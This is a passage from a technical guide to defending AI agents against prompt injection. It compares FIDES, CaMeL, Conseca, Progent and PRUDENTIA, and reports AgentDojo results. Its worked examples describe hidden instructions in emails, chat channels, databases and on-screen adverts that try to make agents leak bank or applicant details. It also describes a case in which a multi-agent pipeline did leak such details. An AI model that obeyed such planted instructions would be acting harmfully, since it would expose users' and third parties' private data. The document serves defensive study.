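It can instead assume that the result contains everything the tool received. This is how FIDES works, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES attaches labels to data and combines them whenever a tool or model produces something new. One label records whether the data is trusted, and a result is untrusted if any of its sources is. Another lists who may read the data, and a result keeps only the readers that all its sources share. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl may read one letter, and Ana, Ben and Dora may read another. A summary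 of both gets this label:

{Ana, Ben, Carl} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Dora} = {Ana, Ben}

The label stays correct even if a tool hides one letter inside the other, because it doesn't depend on what the text appears to say.

Confinement makes these labels more reliable. A fresh, confined instance that receives one lease can base its result only on that lease and its own code. An unconfined server could read Ana's tax return from the disk and add it to the result, and the host would still label the result as though it came from the lease alone.

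FIDES assumes that tools and their descriptions are trustworthy, which isn't safe with a stranger's server. The host should label such a server's results as untrusted even when the input was trusted. Someone also needs to review or replace the tool descriptions, because the model reads them before any result arrives.

### A small task with FIDES

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise her last three emails and send the summary to Ben, her business partner, who also received all three. One email, from an applicant, contains a hidden instruction for the agent to send tenants' bank details to another address.

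FIDES uses two models. One plans the task and chooses the tools. The other is quarantined, which means that it can read untrusted text but can't use any tools. Simon Willison proposed this division in 2023. The task then takes three calls:

1. The planning model calls `read_emails(number=3)`. The host labels the emails as untrusted, with Ana and Ben among their permitted readers. It stores them in a variable called `#read_emails_0` and shows the planning model only that name.
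2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise `#read_emails_0`. The host stores the summary as `#query_llm_0`, with the emails' labels.
3. The planning model calls `send_message(to=Ben, message=#query_llm_0)`. The host checks that only trusted text led to this call and that Ben may read the summary. It then inserts the text and sends the message.

The planning model never reads the hidden instruction, so the instruction can't prompt it to look up bank details. The quarantined model might follow the instruction, but it has only the three emails and no tools, so at worst it will write a misleading or empty summary.

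The planning model can also open a variable and read it. The host then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and refuses to send the message. This is safe, but it often prevents the agent from finishing its task.

As a useful compromise, the quarantined model can give the planning model only a yes-or-no answer about the emails. If Ana wants any request for a viewing added to her calendar, the quarantined model can check whether the emails contain one. An attacker then controls only one bit of what the planning model receives, which is too little for an instruction. The quarantined model extracts the date and time into another variable, which the planning model passes to the calendar without seeing its contents.

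### The same task with CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, has the planning model write the whole plan before any tool runs. The model sees Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, and produces a short program in a restricted form of Python:

```python
emails = read_emails(number=3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these emails", emails)
send_message(to="ben@example.com", body=summary)
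```

CaMeL's own interpreter then runs the program. It tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, according to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026). CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, but unlike KeyKOS keys, they describe data and don't grant access to anything. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tags and allows or refuses the call. Here Ben's address came from Ana's request and Ben may read the emails, so the message goes out.

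The hidden instruction can't add a line to a program that already exists, but it could still change the values that the program uses. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address there, and sends Bob a message. Anyone in the channel could post a false address for Bob. The program would then run as planned but send the message to the wrong person.

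A policy that requires a trusted recipient prevents this, but it also blocks the message when the address in the channel is genuine. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, finds such conflicts before the program runs by checking every path through it against the policies. If a path violates a policy, CaMeLoT gives the planning model an example. The model can then rewrite the program, for instance to take Bob's address from a trusted contact list.

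Neither system tracks every way that data can influence an agent. FIDES stops direct copying, but someone who can see which calls the agent makes may still learn about the data from them. If Ana's agent emails a plumber only when a tenant reports a leak, the plumber learns of the leak just by receiving an email.

CaMeL's interpreter can also fail to track how a condition affects a value. Suppose a program sets `approve` to true, then changes it to false if an applicant's letter mentions debts. If the letter doesn't, the program skips the change, and `approve` may keep its trusted tag even though the applicant's text decided its value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets out formal rules that prevent this by ensuring that changes to untrusted data can't change any value the system accepts as trusted.

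### When a tool is itself an agent

Data can lose its label when it passes to a tool that contains a model planning its own work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

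The instruction didn't affect the database agent or the coordinator, because their planning models didn't receive the data. But the coordinator included the summary in its written request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted instructions. That model then added a line to the notification agent's program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

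The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planning model reads the instruction, which must not contain anything from a tool. The data travels separately as variables with its tags attached. A third-party server that does its own planning would have to support this split and actually enforce it. A user can't assume either, so it is safer to treat such a server as an ordinary outward tool if it has a network connection.

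### Check each call against rules

FIDES and CaMeL change how an agent plans. A simpler approach is to leave the agent unchanged and check each call against a list of rules, such as "send Slack messages only to Alice".

Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, present Conseca, a Google prototype in which a language model writes the rules for each task. The model receives the user's request and trusted information, such as email addresses and folder names, but not email contents. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote rules that allowed messages only from the user to work addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbade deleting anything. Ordinary code then enforced the rules, so injected text couldn't override them.

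*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can also update its rules during a task. Suppose a user asks an agent to do what a to-do email says. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The task in the email is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's own Slack account, so a language model proposes adding the tools for this. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules and finds that the new ones allow more, so they need approval. Once the agent has the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting messages to that name. Progent accepts this change automatically because it only narrows the rules.

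One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This might lead the language model to propose a rule that allows the forwarding, but the rule can't take effect without the user's approval. In tests, only 6% of updates widened the rules, so a user would review far fewer requests than if every call needed approval.

Progent is one of the easier systems to add to an existing agent. It can run as a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. Progent also has integrations with LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two widely used kits for building agents. The proxy can't check the host's built-in tools, because their calls don't pass through it.

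Rules about calls are weaker than labels at controlling what a message contains. The rule in the Slack example fixes the recipient but accepts any message, so it would allow a summary that included a password. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent doesn't cover attacks on the agent's written answers, and that people who write its rules by hand can make mistakes.

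### Let code move the data

A model can also write a program that passes data directly from one tool to the next. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* gives the example of copying customers' contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a sales database. The details stay where the program runs unless the program prints or returns them. The host can also replace personal details with placeholders before any output reaches the model, as it did with the names in the furniture maker's contract. Neither the model nor the company that runs it then receives those details.

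However, hiding data from the model doesn't limit where the program sends it. If the model reads an injected instruction before writing the program, the program could send the whole spreadsheet to an attacker in one call, without the data ever entering the model's context. CaMeL avoids this by having the model write the program before it reads anything untrusted, and by checking the tags at each call.

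Cloudflare runs such programs in isolated Workers like those described earlier, but warns in its documentation that isolation doesn't replace authorization. It tells developers to enforce permissions inside the MCP tools and host functions that the programs use to reach outside systems. In the ten-server example, the host would apply its checks to the functions for email and search.

A programming language can also track private data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes Scala programs in which private data has a special type called `Classified`.

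### How much security, and at what cost?

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. It places attackers' instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. The tests used different models and attacks, so the results in the table aren't directly comparable.

| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with the system | Effect on ordinary tasks |
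|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 152 and 0 | Completion fell from about 82% to 52% |
| Multi-CaMeL with five models | AgentDojo, with the tools divided among agents | 12.9% and 0.0% | Completion fell by about 25 percentage points on a separate industrial benchmark |
| Progent with GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% and 1.0% | Little change |
| Conseca with Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 computer tasks | No rate measured | Completed tasks fell from 14 to 12 |

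No attack succeeded in Progent's tests when a person reviewed the rules. This result is impressive because the tests simulated a careless user who approved every wider rule. But some of Progent's rules came from a language model that had read untrusted text, so its guarantee depends on the quality of the approvals.

FIDES blocked every attack that broke its policies, but almost half of the ordinary tasks failed. Some failed because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Completion also depends on the policy. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested the same GPT-4o agent under two policies. The agent completed 33.2% of tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from.

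CaMeL also reduces task completion less for newer models. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, multi-CaMeL reduced completion on the industrial benchmark by about 14 percentage points. These models resisted nearly all the attacks without it, so a user would lose about one task in seven to stop attacks that rarely work. That is not worthwhile for an agent that reads a few known websites, but it makes more sense for one that reads email from strangers and can make payments.

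Labels can also reduce how often an agent has to ask for approval. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues present PRUDENTIA, Microsoft's successor to FIDES, in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026). Its planning model knows the labels and rules and can plan around them. With OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average total of 19.2 approvals for successful AgentDojo tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

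PRUDENTIA also blocked every attack in a test with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, where between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. It needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which doesn't require the planning model to read anything on the page.

These tests mostly assume honest tools. *A2M* (2026) tested FIDES-style labels on GLM-4.6 against attacks through the results of third-party MCP tools. In three kinds of attack, 11.1% to 22.9% of attempts still succeeded. An attack designed to waste resources multiplied the agent's costs by 9.0 with the labels, down from 32.4 without them. The test covered only one model and one set of rules, but it supports confining a third-party server as well as labelling its results.

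### Tasks that depend on untrusted text

Requests like "do what my manager's email asks" are the hardest for these systems, because the instructions are in the email and a planning model that can't read it can't determine which tools to use. Conseca blocked an inappropriate request to forward security emails in every task except the one where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. Costa and colleagues found that 43.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, but only 5% of its office tasks, required tool calls that depended on what the agent read. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions.

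PRUDENTIA handles such requests by having the user vouch for the text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. This works only if the user reads the email. The host should display it as plain text so that the user can see any hidden instructions.

Plans made in advance also work poorly when tools return unexpected results. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the code that processes a tool's result before it has seen one, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. Even then, a tool that had no data for the requested dates sometimes returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued as if it had received the data it requested.

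The problem is worse for an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write a complete plan before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo, and the leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. An attacker could still influence which branch ran. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could lead the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan included a step for closing cookie notices.

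A reply to a stranger poses a different problem, because both the recipient and the content depend on untrusted text. Suppose an applicant emails Ana to ask whether a flat allows dogs and when it will be free. Ana can approve the applicant's email address, and the host can give the quarantined model only the applicant's message and the flat's public listing. An injected instruction might make the reply rude or wrong, but the reply couldn't include a tenant's bank details, because the quarantined model never received them.

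If the listing doesn't say when the flat will be free, the answer must come from the current tenant's record, which the applicant isn't allowed to read. A reply written from the whole record would inherit that restriction, so the host would block it. The host can instead have the quarantined model extract only the moving-out date, in a fixed format. The host then asks Ana whether to release the date. A date within the next year carries at most about 8.5 bits of information, far too little to encode an account number.
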